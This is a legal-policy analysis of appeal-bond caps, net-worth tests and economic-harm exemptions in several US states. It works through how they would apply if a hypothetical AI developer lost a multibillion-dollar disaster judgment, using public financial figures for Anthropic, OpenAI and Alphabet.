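In Florida, the size of the bond depends heavily on whether the victims sue as a class. The Florida Senate's *Limitations on supersedeas bond; exception* (2023) caps the bond at $50 million for each appellant but excludes certified class actions. The Florida Senate's *Bonds in class actions; limitations* (2024) applies to those, but it limits only the security for punitive damages, with the $100 million ceiling that FindLaw reproduces. On a plain reading, a developer that lost a class action would need full security for its $10 billion in compensatory damages. It would need only about $50 million if the victims had joined in an ordinary suit and won the same total in one judgment.

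Mississippi's two versions of its cap differ just as widely. In 2001, some years after a $625 million bond had pushed Loewen into settling, the state's supreme court limited the security for punitive damages to the lowest of 125% of the judgment, 10% of net worth and $100 million. The hypothetical developer would have posted $100 million for the punitive damages and $12.5 billion for the rest. The legislature's 2016 law also covers compensatory damages, so the total falls from $12.6 billion to $35 million. Only $65 million of that drop comes from the lower fixed sum. Because the 2001 limit was a court rule, a lawyer in Mississippi should also check its current version.

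The attorneys general suing OpenAI may get little security during an appeal because of their own states' caps. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they are using a consumer-protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. If Arkansas or Kansas alone won a judgment of that size, and its cap applied to the whole sum, OpenAI could stay enforcement with a $25 million bond, or 2.7% of what it owed. Idaho would have more security if most of the award were compensatory.

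### Counting debtors and judgments

The total bond required under a fixed-dollar cap depends on what the court applies the cap to. In Texas, the state supreme court's latest ruling applies it to each debtor. The case began when a crane fell on an apartment building in a storm and killed Kiersten Smith. The trial court held three related construction companies jointly liable for more than $360 million in compensatory damages, and they posted one $25 million bond to cover all three.

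In May 2026 the court decided 5–4 that each company needed $25 million in security, or $75 million in total. Writing for the majority in *In re Greystar Development & Construction, L.P.*, Busby reasoned that the statute defines security as a bond posted by "a judgment debtor," and that Texas law generally treats appeals and collection debtor by debtor. If one debtor's $25 million covered every debtor, it could even protect companies that had not appealed.

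Huddle, dissenting in *In re Greystar Development & Construction, L.P.*, would have applied the cap to each bond, no matter how many debtors shared it. She warned that five defendants who jointly owed $100 million might have to post $125 million. The majority replied that the defendants could share a bond for $100 million plus interest and costs, as long as the surety would owe the full amount if any one of them lost.

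Huddle's worry was plausible. *A $152M Supersedeas Bond in $30.7M Case?* (Casady, 2025) describes a trial judge who relied on an earlier ruling in the same litigation to require a bond of more than $150 million from a group of companies over a $30.7 million verdict. An appeals court put that order on hold.

The decision also surprised some people who had lobbied for the cap. According to TCJL's *SCOTX Rules That $25 Million Cap on Amount of Supersedeas Bond Applies*, the group and its allies believed they had won a single overall limit in 2003. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Orders Pronounced June 22, 2026* (2026) granted the companies a stay, asked for a response and left the case pending, so anyone relying on the ruling should check the case's current status.

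The dispute matters less for an AI developer than it did for the construction companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI names five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman. If a Texas court entered the hypothetical $15 billion judgment jointly against six debtors like these, they would have to post at most $150 million in total, which is still only 1% of the judgment.

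The number of judgments matters far more. Suppose 1,000 victims each won a separate judgment against the invented developer for $10 million in compensatory damages and $5 million in punitive damages. Texas would require a bond of about $11 million for each judgment, which is below the cap. The developer would have to post about $11 billion to stay enforcement of all the judgments, compared with $25 million if the victims had won the same total in one judgment.

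Victims of a disaster in Texas therefore have a reason to keep their judgments separate, while the developer has a reason to combine them. Florida adopted a combined cap for the cigarette companies after the *Engle* class broke up into individual suits. ATRA reports that a 2009 law limited the total security for all of those cases to $200 million. A developer facing thousands of claims would want the same protection, and a legislature should consider how much security the plaintiffs would lose.

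### The developer under the Texas rule

If the invented developer loses a single $15 billion judgment in a Texas state court, the three terms of the formula are:

- a full amount of $11 billion, or $11.5 billion if the court counts interest on the punitive damages
- half of net worth, which is $15 billion if the judgment itself does not count as a liability
- the fixed sum of $25 million

The fixed-dollar cap is the lowest, so the developer posts $25 million, and the coverage ratio is about 0.17%. That would pay 12 days of interest on the judgment. The developer's net cash outflow reaches the same amount in little more than a day.

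Courts could do little to protect the creditor further. FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 52.006* bars an appellate court from raising the security above the cap. A trial judge may forbid the developer to transfer assets to avoid paying, but may not interfere with its spending in the normal course of business, even though that spending is the main danger to the creditor when a company loses $8 billion a year.

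Without the fixed-dollar cap, the security would be $11 billion, which is 440 times the capped amount and 73% of the judgment. The net-worth cap, set at half of the developer's net worth, would not reduce that figure unless net worth fell below $22 billion. With a cap of 10% of net worth, the share that Florida uses for punitive damages in class actions, the developer would post $3 billion, covering 20% of the judgment.

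So two Texas-style rules that both claim to balance the parties' interests can produce $25 million or $11 billion for the same judgment.

### The Oklahoma decision

In 2009 Oklahoma capped security at $25 million and removed the requirement to bond punitive damages. The state's supreme court struck down the law in *Douglas v. Cox Retirement Properties* in June 2013.

The court invalidated the whole act containing the cap, for a reason unrelated to appeal bonds. The Oklahoma Constitution generally limits each act to one subject, and this one changed many areas of civil litigation. The court held that the legislature had combined unrelated measures, forcing members to accept or reject them together.

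The legislature met in a special session that September and passed much of the act again as separate bills. ATRA does not list a new bond cap among them, but its list also omits Arizona's cap, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists. A lawyer in Oklahoma should check the current text of title 12, section 990.4. Oklahoma's older $25 million cap for tobacco companies came from a separate 2001 law.

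*Douglas* gives little help to a creditor challenging a cap in another state, because the court did not decide whether capping security is unfair to people who have won damages. Rendleman expected most caps to survive such a challenge. He thought a cap on security for compensatory damages was more vulnerable than one for punitive damages, and that caps protecting a favored group of defendants were most at risk. A generous cap for AI developers alone would invite a challenge on that ground.

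### Do caps protect appeals or shift risk?

ATRA argues that without caps, a company facing a huge judgment may have to either risk bankruptcy to post a bond or give up its appeal. The invented developer would face roughly that choice in federal court, where the usual formula would require a $16.5 billion bond, which is more than its cash. Supporters of caps also point out that reversals are common. They told the Illinois Supreme Court that the state's appellate court changed some aspect of the judgment in over 32% of civil cases. That is a good reason to keep appeals open. But if the figure is right, the judgment stood unchanged in about two-thirds of cases, and those winners needed to be able to collect.

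A legislature could instead give judges discretion to lower the bond. Supporters of caps object that a judge who allowed an extreme judgment is very unlikely to show the defendant mercy afterward. That concern is fair, but it mainly supports quick appellate review of the bond. In *Price*, the trial judge who had awarded $10.1 billion himself cut the bond by more than 40%.

Some supporters claim more for caps than the evidence allows. They have argued that fear of unaffordable bonds drove the tobacco companies into the $246 billion settlement of 1998. Rendleman, who had studied the Mississippi case that led up to the settlement, found this argument strained. As far as he knew, the companies had not mentioned bonds when they settled. Minnesota adopted a $150 million cap although opponents argued that no business there had gone bankrupt under the state's 1979 bond law.

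The main objection to caps is that they shift the risk of non-payment from the company to the people it harmed. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing before the appeal ends and leaving the victims nothing beyond the security. The victims' expected loss is about $1.5 billion if the developer posts $25 million, and $400 million if it posts $11 billion.

The larger bond would cost the developer about $330 million in premiums at a one-time 3% charge. On these assumptions, the extra security is worth more to the victims than the developer pays for it if the chance of collapse is above 3%. This leaves out the burden of tying up $11 billion in collateral, which could hurt the developer much more than the premium and could even cause the collapse. Still, the comparison shows that the dispute should focus on the developer's chance of collapse, because a cap could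 cost victims a great deal unless the developer is sure to survive.

Rendleman found no record of a debtor using a cap to avoid paying. That was reassuring in 2006, when the debtors he had in mind were cigarette companies that could pay the states about $10 billion a year and remain in business. It is much less reassuring for a developer that depends on investors to cover its losses. Investors may well stop paying after a $15 billion judgment, which is when the creditor would need the security.

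Fixed-dollar caps also favor large defendants. Under the Texas rule, a company worth $20 million that owes $15 million in compensatory damages posts $10 million, which is half of its net worth and two-thirds of the debt. The hypothetical developer posts less than a tenth of one percent of its net worth. The net-worth cap can help a small company, but the company remains far more exposed than the developer to the pressures that caps are supposed to relieve.

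The political history of the tobacco caps also weakens the supporters' case. Many states had a financial reason to protect the tobacco companies, because they were counting on the settlement payments and some planned to borrow against them. The head of a California manufacturers' group said that the state's cap "never would have happened" if California had not needed the tobacco money. Trial lawyers in Nevada dropped their opposition to a cap for the same reason, according to the industry's lobbyists. AI developers don't owe the states comparable payments. A state that depended on a developer for taxes or jobs might have a similar incentive to protect it, but that would be a poor reason to leave disaster victims unprotected.

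Rendleman's proposal is a reasonable compromise. He would start with the full amount, let the judge reduce it for good cause, and cap only the part for punitive damages, at $25 million to $50 million. This would keep victims' actual losses secured while helping defendants appeal punitive awards, which courts cut most often. For the invented developer, the bond would start at just over $11 billion. Posting that much would nearly exhaust the company's cash, so the judge's power to reduce it would be essential.

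### Whether the old sums suit judgments in the billions

Caps such as $25 million and $50 million could provide substantial security in most large cases when legislatures chose them. Rendleman compared caps with a list of the 100 largest verdicts of 2005. A $25 million cap would have affected 68 of them, a $50 million cap 26, and a $100 million cap 16. Rendleman admitted that any cap was somewhat arbitrary. All 100 verdicts together came to $8.2 billion, little more than half of what the hypothetical developer owes in one case.

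A $25 million cap gives the victims of the largest disasters the least protection as a share of their loss. A bond of that size secures 25% of a $100 million judgment, 2.5% of a $1 billion judgment and about 0.17% of a $15 billion judgment.

Adjusting for inflation would not solve this. Florida adjusts its cap every year and Michigan every five years, while Texas set its cap at $25 million in 2003 without providing for adjustment. That sum would be perhaps $45 million in today's money, which is 0.3% of the hypothetical judgment. Even a $1 billion cap, forty times the present one, would secure less than 7% of the judgment.

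Supporters could reply that the largest judgments most need appellate review, and *Engle* supports this point. But that need justifies only a cap the defendant can afford, which for a company with $12 billion in cash could be far above $25 million. A legislature that wants to keep security affordable while still protecting victims should tie the limit to the debtor's resources and drop the fixed sum for judgments of this size.

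A net-worth cap works only as well as the court can measure net worth. A cap of half the hypothetical developer's net worth would be $15 billion if the court used net assets, but $150 billion if it used the company's private valuation. The higher cap would not limit the bond.

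## Measuring an AI developer's net worth

For a bond cap, net worth generally means the debtor's assets minus its liabilities. Much of the case law comes from Texas, where a debtor can limit its bond to half its net worth and creditors often dispute the figure. Later Texas courts cite Frost (2005), in *Ramco Oil & Gas, Ltd. v. Anglo Dutch (Tenge) L.L.C*, for measuring assets and liabilities by generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard rules for American company accounts.

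Texas also caps appeal bonds at $25 million, so a company's exact net worth rarely matters there if it is more than $50 million. It does matter when the debtor is a small subsidiary, or when a giant company owes more than it owns on its books. It would matter a great deal under a cap based only on net worth.

### Proving the figure in court

Under Texas Rule 24.2, reprinted in *Part 2 · Appeals from Trial Court Judgments and Orders*, the debtor must first provide a sworn statement of its net worth, with complete, detailed information about its assets and liabilities. The clerk must accept the statement, and it is enough to set the bond unless the creditor contests it.

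Texas courts can reject a claim of net worth that lacks detail. Sua Sponte's *Superseding at Half Net Worth Requires “Complete, Detailed Information”*, a post on a Texas appeals blog, describes a debtor named Abel who gave totals for categories such as "cash equivalents" but attached no documents. She also left out the year, make and model of a truck or trailer. The court held that she could not use half of her claimed net worth to set the bond. An AI developer that listed "servers, $20 billion" would be making the same mistake. It should list its chips by type, number, age and location, along with any lender's claim on them.

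A creditor that doubts a debtor's statement of its net worth can file a contest, demand documents and question witnesses. The judge then holds a hearing at which the debtor must prove its net worth, as the law firm Butler Snow's *How to attack a negative net worth affidavit part I* (2021) explains. The judge must state the net worth and the facts behind it. Lexplug's *In Re Smith* summarizes a case in which a trial judge failed to do this for two debtors, finding one to be worth $1,142,951 without explaining the figure and making no finding for the other.

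These hearings can decide whether the creditor gets any security. Texas courts have concluded that a debtor with a negative net worth need not post any. Butler Snow points out that this encourages debtors to be creative about their net worth. EnviroPower, a two-person company that developed sites for coal-fired power plants, swore to a net worth of minus $12 million when it owed the investment bank Bear Stearns $1.6 million, according to the Texas Court of Appeals (2008). In *White v. Pottorff*, Stoddart describes a man with a judgment of more than $30 million against him who filed a $100 bond and swore that his debts exceeded his assets by over $1 million. After a two-day hearing, the trial judge disbelieved part of his evidence.

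A debtor that fails to prove its net worth can lose the benefit of the cap. In a case before the Texas Court of Appeals (2022), the trial judge struck out the statement of a debtor named Crowder and set the deposit at the full compensatory damages plus costs. Butler Snow's *How to attack a negative net worth affidavit part II* (2021) describes a case in which a creditor's accounting expert testified that several debtors had not followed GAAP, and the judge found that none of them had proved a net worth. If that happened to the invented developer under a rule with only a net-worth cap, its bond would return to the full $11 billion under the Texas formula. In Texas, the $25 million cap would presumably still protect it.

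### Book value and market value

The hypothetical developer has a book net worth of $30 billion, but investors value it at $300 billion. The table caps the bond at half of net worth, with no fixed dollar limit. It applies this cap to the full $11 billion bond under the Texas formula and to the $16.5 billion bond that would result if the formula also covered punitive damages.

| How the court measures net worth | Net worth | 50% cap | Security if the full amount is $11bn | Security if the full amount is $16.5bn |
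|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book value, ignoring the judgment | $30bn | $15bn | $11bn | $15bn |
| Book value, after deducting the judgment | $15bn | $7.5bn | $7.5bn | $7.5bn |
| Private valuation | $300bn | $150bn | $11bn | $16.5bn |

A private valuation is usually the price of a share in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects the profits investors hope for. A balance sheet mostly records what the company paid for its assets, less wear and tear. In a 2008 opinion that follows *Ramco*, a Texas court of appeals explained that accountants generally do not recognize a gain in an asset's value until the owner realizes it, normally by selling. On that approach, the developer's net worth is $30 billion.

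Creditors may cite a 2025 decision that seems to go the other way, the Supreme Court of Texas' *In re Martin Lee Kay*. Kay owed his ex-wife about $54 million and held nearly 8.3 million shares in his private start-up, Entera. He swore to a net worth of $754,373. His experts valued the shares at zero because securities law restricted their sale, and he had tried and failed to sell or borrow against them. An appraisal Entera had commissioned put the shares at $46 million, and his ex-wife's experts put them at $182 million. The trial judge believed her experts, found that Kay was worth $147 million and required a $25 million bond. The Supreme Court let the finding stand because Kay had the burden of proof and the trial judge was entitled to decide which experts to believe.

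But Kay owned the shares, whereas the hypothetical developer's $300 billion valuation is the wealth of its shareholders. *Kay* is therefore a better precedent for measuring a founder's or an investor's net worth than the company's.

A developer's valuation is evidence of whether it can afford a bond. A developer valued at $300 billion could raise $15 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company. If its books understate its resources by a factor of ten, a cap based on book value may be too low. But investors set the valuation before the judgment, and nobody knows what they would pay after it. Courts should use book value for the cap and consider the valuation only when deciding whether the bond would cause hardship.

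### Whether the judgment counts as a liability

Deducting the $15 billion judgment from the developer's net worth would lower the bond cap from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. A Dallas appeals court rejected this method in 2010, holding that the plain language of the Texas statute does not include a contingent money judgment in the calculation. The debtor had argued that the legislature wanted to help people appeal. The judges replied that if this had been the only aim, the legislature would not have required any security.

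The Dallas court was right, because deducting the judgment from net worth would give the creditor less security the more it had won. If the judgment were deducted and the cap alone set the bond, the hypothetical developer would post $10 billion on a $10 billion judgment, $7.5 billion on a $15 billion judgment, and nothing on a judgment of $30 billion or more, which would leave victims of the worst disasters with no protection during the appeal.

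A judge who starts from a developer's accounts needs to know whether they already deduct the judgment. GAAP requires a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. If the developer has recorded the $15 billion judgment, its balance sheet will show the $15 billion of net worth left after deducting it, and the judge should add the judgment back. A developer that has told investors it expects to win on appeal probably has not recorded the loss, and it will have trouble explaining to the judge why it now wants to deduct the judgment.

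A court measuring net worth must also decide whether to count insurance as an asset. The Texas law firm Cooper & Scully lists insurance policies among the assets that are hard to value for this purpose. If the court doesn't count the judgment as a liability, it also shouldn't count a policy that would pay only that judgment as an asset. Otherwise the policy would raise the bond cap, even though the developer can't use the money for anything else.

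### The date of the measurement

The Texas rule uses a debtor's "current" net worth. In Texas Court of Appeals (2012), the debtors wanted the trial judge to measure their net worth as of the hearing date, by which time they had become poorer. The court noted that a debtor must file its net worth statement when it posts its security, which suggests that the filing date is the relevant one.

For an AI developer, this means a date after the catastrophe, probably years after. The creditor cannot use the developer's wealth on the day before the disaster, even if the developer has since lost most of its customers. Market evidence must also be recent. In *Kay*, the appraisal that Entera commissioned cut the price from the last funding round by 27.15% for changes in the market and the company since that round, and applied a 40% discount because the shares were difficult to sell. The discount for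 changes since the last round could be much larger after a disaster.

Measuring net worth at the filing date also protects the creditor from delay. If none of the hypothetical developer's net cash outflow buys lasting assets, its net worth falls by about $670 million each month between the filing and the hearing, which would lower a bond cap set at 50% of net worth by about $330 million.

### Convertible notes and negative net worth

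A valuable AI developer can have a low net worth on its balance sheet. Developers have raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares the lender will receive, and the company may have to record a larger liability.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from the rising value of its convertible notes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating loss was only $693 million. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, considers the notes already converted for practical purposes (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Once the notes legally convert, the liability disappears and net worth rises by tens of billions of dollars, although no cash changes hands.

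Suppose $10 billion of the hypothetical developer's liabilities are convertible notes, and a rise in its valuation makes them worth $45 billion. Its liabilities increase from $30 billion to $65 billion, and its net worth falls from $30 billion to minus $5 billion. In Texas, it could then argue that it does not have to post even the usual $25 million bond, although investors value it more highly than ever.

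A judge who follows GAAP strictly would have to accept that argument. A legislature that uses a net-worth cap should tell courts to treat convertible notes as shares when the holders can no longer demand cash. Until it does, creditors should ask for the terms of every convertible note during discovery.

### Models, chips and compute contracts

A developer's most important asset may barely appear on its balance sheet. US accounting rules generally treat research and development as an expense in the year the company pays for it. A company that spends $5 billion training a model may therefore record little or no asset for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the company bought the same weights from someone else, it could record them as a large asset.

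A developer that follows GAAP is not hiding anything by leaving its model weights out of its net worth. A creditor might still argue that valuing them at zero is absurd, and Texas judges have been skeptical of such claims from individuals. In a 2009 Texas Court of Appeals case, a doctor named Newsome swore that her total assets were no more than $106,000 and gave no value to her medical practice. The trial judge found this not credible and set a $250,000 bond. Even so, model weights are poor backing for a judgment, because a rival may release a better model before the appeal ends, and few buyers would want a model that a jury had just linked to a disaster.

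Chips are easier to value, since the company paid a known price for them and writes that price down over several years. The main danger is that newer chips will reduce their resale value faster than the accounts assume. Creditors may also find fewer chips than they expect, because developers have rented much of their computing power. Anthropic spent just $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), though it has begun to buy chips for data centers that other companies operate. OpenAI spent $46 million in the first quarter, according to The Information's review of its accounts (reported in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*).

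The largest sums are in contracts for future computing. Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including contracts it signed after September 30, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI had around $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March, but Dina reports that it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. Accountants normally do not record a commitment to buy future computing as a liability, because the supplier has not provided it yet.

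Courts should leave these contracts out of the calculation too. If they deducted the whole price, either company would have a net worth far below zero, and the Texas rule would require no bond from two of the most valuable companies in the world. The developer also gets computing power for its money. The 2012 Texas decision supports this approach by analogy, since it let the trial judge disregard taxes the debtors might never owe.

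The contracts could still reduce what the creditor can collect later. Tully counts seven Anthropic deals worth $630 billion, of which 70%, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. If customers left after a disaster, a developer with such commitments would have to pay for capacity it could not use. A court could reasonably deduct the developer's expected loss on such a contract, if the developer can prove it, but not the contract's full price.

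### Money that investors have promised

Investors often commit money to a developer in stages. In July 2026, Amazon still had $15 billion to provide under its agreement with Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing.

A promise of this kind normally adds nothing to the company's net worth until the investor pays. If the invented developer had a similar $15 billion promise and the court counted it, its net worth would rise to $45 billion and the 50% cap to $22.5 billion. But the developer could not use the money as collateral, and if the promise came with conditions, a catastrophe might prevent the developer from meeting them. The creditor would have a decent argument for counting an unconditional promise from a solvent investor, especially if the developer could enforce it in court.

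Money that investors have paid for new shares counts in full toward a developer's net worth. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company was selling about 97% of the shares and existing shareholders the rest. A court that relied on a balance sheet from before the offering would miss almost $80 billion.

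### Parents, subsidiaries and foundations

A Texas judge has to state the net worth of each judgment debtor, as the court explained in *Texas Black Iron Inc v North American Interpipe Inc* (2021). Only the assets of the companies that lost the case count, and other companies in the group may hold its money.

Suppose the invented developer sells its chatbot through a subsidiary that has $500 million in assets and owes its parent $460 million, leaving it a net worth of $40 million. If the $15 billion judgment is against the subsidiary alone, a cap of half its net worth limits the bond to $20 million. If the judgment is also against the parent, a Texas-style rule without a fixed-dollar limit would require an $11 billion bond.

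The creditor could try to show, under the alter ego doctrine, that the subsidiary was never truly separate. Courts do not accept that argument easily, and the weeks after a judgment are a bad time to investigate it. Plaintiffs should find out before trial which company trained the model, which one released it and which one holds the cash. This is one reason it made sense for Florida to name five OpenAI entities in its complaint.

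A parent company's net worth includes the value of its shares in its subsidiaries, but not the wealth of the people or institutions that control the parent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to choose a majority of the company's directors, holds a class of stock with no economic rights. The founders' company also holds stock with no economic rights, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If a court entered a judgment against the trust, neither its control of the board nor the company's cash would count toward its net worth.

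Ordinary shares in a developer count toward the net worth of a foundation or investor that owns them, even though they add nothing to the developer's own. A foundation with a 10% stake in the hypothetical developer would hold shares worth $30 billion at the latest valuation, as much as the developer's entire net worth on its own books. Under *Kay*, a judge could accept that figure or a discounted one. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic and in April 2026 reported a stake worth about $74 billion ($42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in preferred stock), according to Fortune (2026). That figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which had risen to $965 billion by June. If Amazon were a co-defendant, its stake would count toward its net worth.

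### Current figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet

A judge should distinguish between a developer's valuation, net assets, cash and cash flow, because a developer can look strong by one measure and weak by another.

More public information is now available about Anthropic than about any other specialist developer. It sold shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which implied a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion counting all potential shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026, citing CNBC). The next day the price rose as high as $114.99, briefly valuing the company above $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Market value would be an awkward basis for a bond because it can move by half a trillion dollars in a day.

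Tully puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, citing the October prospectus, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion, perhaps because he includes other investments. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-banks with more cash at the end of June.

Less is public about OpenAI, which filed for an IPO confidentially. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion in June 2026. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The $21 billion gap does not measure cash flow, because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash.

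Alphabet, Google's parent, is the diversified company in the table. Its figures come from its annual report for 2024, so a court would need the newer figures in Alphabet's quarterly filings.

| Company | Valuation | Net assets | Cash and similar investments | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5tn (IPO price, November 18, 2026) | In the balance sheet in its prospectus; the IPO has since added almost $80bn | $122bn (October 2026 prospectus, before the IPO) | $3.93bn from operations, about $3.45bn after capital spending (first half of 2026) |
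| OpenAI | $852bn (June 2026) | No public filing | No public filing | No public filing; spending exceeded revenue by $21bn in 2025 |
| Alphabet | About $2.3tn (end of 2024) | $325bn (end of 2024) | $96bn (end of 2024) | $125bn from operations, about $73bn after capital spending (2024) |

Anthropic's finances are much stronger than the invented developer's. A $16.5 billion bond would equal about 14% of the cash Anthropic held before its IPO, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not afford one. Its finances could change during a two-year appeal, however. According to Rijo, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of $5 billion in short-term compute and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations. OpenAI's spending in 2025 looks more like the invented developer's, and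 a creditor would need discovery to learn how much cash OpenAI has to support it.

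## Lowering the security when it would cause economic harm

A cap applies automatically, but a debtor can also ask the judge to lower the security on the grounds that posting it would seriously harm its business. A rule that allows or requires a court to do this is called an economic-harm exemption. It matters most where there is no cap, as in federal court, where the usual formula would require security worth more than all the cash the hypothetical developer has.

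Every version of the exemption requires the debtor to prove that it qualifies, but the versions differ in how much weight the judge must give to the creditor's risk of losing its money.

### The tests, from strictest to most lenient

The strictest test comes from the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Poplar Grove v. Bache Halsey Stuart* (1979), which gives a debtor two ways to avoid a full bond and puts the burden of proof on the debtor. A wealthy debtor can show that it could easily pay the judgment now and has a sound plan for staying equally solvent during the appeal. A debtor for which a full bond would be an undue financial burden can offer a substitute, such as limits on its financial dealings, if it protects the creditor equally well.

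Under *Poplar Grove*, hardship changes the form of the security more than the amount. The hypothetical developer could not show that it could easily pay, because it owes $15 billion and has $12 billion. It would have to accept financial limits strict enough to replace a $16.5 billion bond. Because it spends $8 billion a year more than it takes in, it would probably have to give up most of its expansion.

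In 1988, after Texaco's trouble with the Pennzoil judgment, Texas adopted a test that also weighed harm to both sides. The debtor had to show that posting the full amount would cause it irreparable harm and that a lower amount would not substantially reduce the creditor's chance of collecting after the appeal. At first the rule did not cover personal-injury and wrongful-death cases, so a developer that lost to the victims of a deadly disaster could not have used it. In a case about property damage alone, the developer might have proved irreparable harm. But it would have had trouble persuading a judge that $4 billion of security protected the creditor nearly as well as $16.5 billion when the developer's net assets could fall by half during the appeal.

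The Seventh Circuit was more flexible in *Olympia Equipment v. Western Union* (1986). Western Union, a telegraph company in financial difficulty, owed $36 million in an antitrust case and could not get a bond. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court could relax the requirement when the debtor was so plainly able to pay that a bond would waste money, or when a full bond would put the debtor's other creditors in undue jeopardy. The court let Western Union pledge assets instead, and later that year it reversed the judgment. Requiring a full bond might have bankrupted the company before then.

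The hypothetical developer has a decent argument under *Olympia* because it has $30 billion of other liabilities, and a full bond would use up the cash it needs to pay them. To prove this, it should list the debts that fall due during the appeal and show which ones it could not pay. Harm to its shareholders or its growth plans would not be enough.

*Dillon v. City of Chicago* (1988) turned these ideas into a list of five factors, which courts elsewhere have borrowed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will a jury in SF decide Anthropic's business fate* (2025), a post on a blog about AI copyright suits, quotes the list from a 2024 decision in Utah:

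- how complicated it would be to collect the judgment
- how long the creditor would wait for payment after winning the appeal
- how confident the judge is that the money will be available
- whether the debtor can so plainly pay that a bond would be a waste of money
- whether the debtor's finances are so precarious that a bond would endanger its other creditors

The Seventh Circuit excused Chicago from posting a bond after the city showed that it set money aside for judgments and had a routine procedure for paying them. The first four factors favor debtors like Chicago, and only the fifth helps a debtor in financial trouble. *Dillon* gives no guidance on how to weigh the fifth against the other four. The fifth factor would favor the invented developer, but the third and fourth would count against it, so the outcome is hard to predict.

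The current Texas test, which dates from 2003, is the easiest to meet. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 52.006*, the debtor must show that it "is likely to suffer substantial economic harm" if it has to post the required amount. It no longer has to prove that the harm would be irreparable, and the test no longer considers the creditor's risk. A judge who finds the harm must lower the security. Cooper & Scully trace the change to legislators who wanted to make appeals easier for debtors. Texas also lets a debtor post alternative security so that it need not sell property its business depends on, but Public.Law's *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 52.007* limits this option to debtors worth less than $10 million.

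| Test | What the debtor must prove | Does the creditor's risk count? | Likely result for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poplar Grove* (1979) | Easy ability to pay, or undue burden plus a substitute that protects the creditor equally | Yes | Full protection in some form |
| Texas, 1988 | Irreparable harm, and little loss of protection for the creditor | Yes | Full amount |
| *Olympia* (1986) | Ability to pay is plain, or a full bond would endanger other creditors | Yes, because the judge can demand other security | Some reduction |
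| *Dillon* (1988) | A favorable balance of five factors | Yes, as part of the balance | Uncertain |
| Texas since 2003 | Substantial economic harm is likely | No | A large reduction, if the $25 million cap did not already apply |

### Proving the harm

The hearing before the trial judge usually decides whether the security is lowered. In Texas, whether a debtor is likely to suffer substantial economic harm is a question of fact, and an appellate court will overturn the trial judge's finding only for abuse of discretion. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas applied that standard in 2012 in a case where the trial judge had already lowered the debtors' security to $400,000. It kept that amount because the evidence supported a finding of harm and the judge had made a substantial reduction.

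A developer should give the court two monthly cash forecasts, one that assumes it posts the bond and one that assumes it doesn't, and any loan agreements that posting the collateral would breach. It also needs evidence that it tried to get a bond. In 2024, lawyers for Donald Trump told a New York appeals court that about 30 sureties had turned him down for a bond on a civil fraud judgment of $464 million. The court let him and his co-defendants post $175 million, or 38% of the judgment, and in 2025 it threw out the financial penalty.

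Refusals by sureties are better evidence than a finance director's opinion, since a surety gives up a large premium by refusing. But the judge should ask what terms the debtor offered. Trump's lawyers said that sureties would not take real estate as collateral, and a surety might likewise refuse a developer's used chips but accept its cash. That refusal would show that the developer offered the wrong collateral, so a smaller bond may not be the right answer.

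### The constitutional argument

A debtor that fails every test can argue that the bond requirement is unconstitutional. Under this argument, a state that offers appeals denies the debtor a fair one if it demands security the debtor cannot provide, because the creditor could sell the company's property before the court decides the appeal. Richer debtors would still get a fair appeal. Texaco made this argument against the Texas rule, but the Supreme Court resolved the case in 1987 without deciding the question.

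The most helpful precedent for debtors is *Lindsey v. Normet* (1972). Oregon required tenants who appealed an eviction to post a bond for twice the rent that would fall due during the appeal, and tenants who lost forfeited the whole sum. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it arbitrarily burdened tenants' appeals. But in the same opinion, the Court accepted that a state does not have to offer a civil appeal if it has provided a fair trial.

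Creditors reply that nobody has a general right to a stay without security, since a debtor can appeal without a bond. They add that a judgment is a kind of property, and that an unsecured stay deprives the creditor of its use and gives nothing in exchange. In *M.L.B. v. S.L.J.* (1996), the Supreme Court did require Mississippi to let a mother appeal the loss of her parental rights even though she could not pay for the court record. But the Court stressed how unusual and important such cases were, and a company's dispute about money is not similar.

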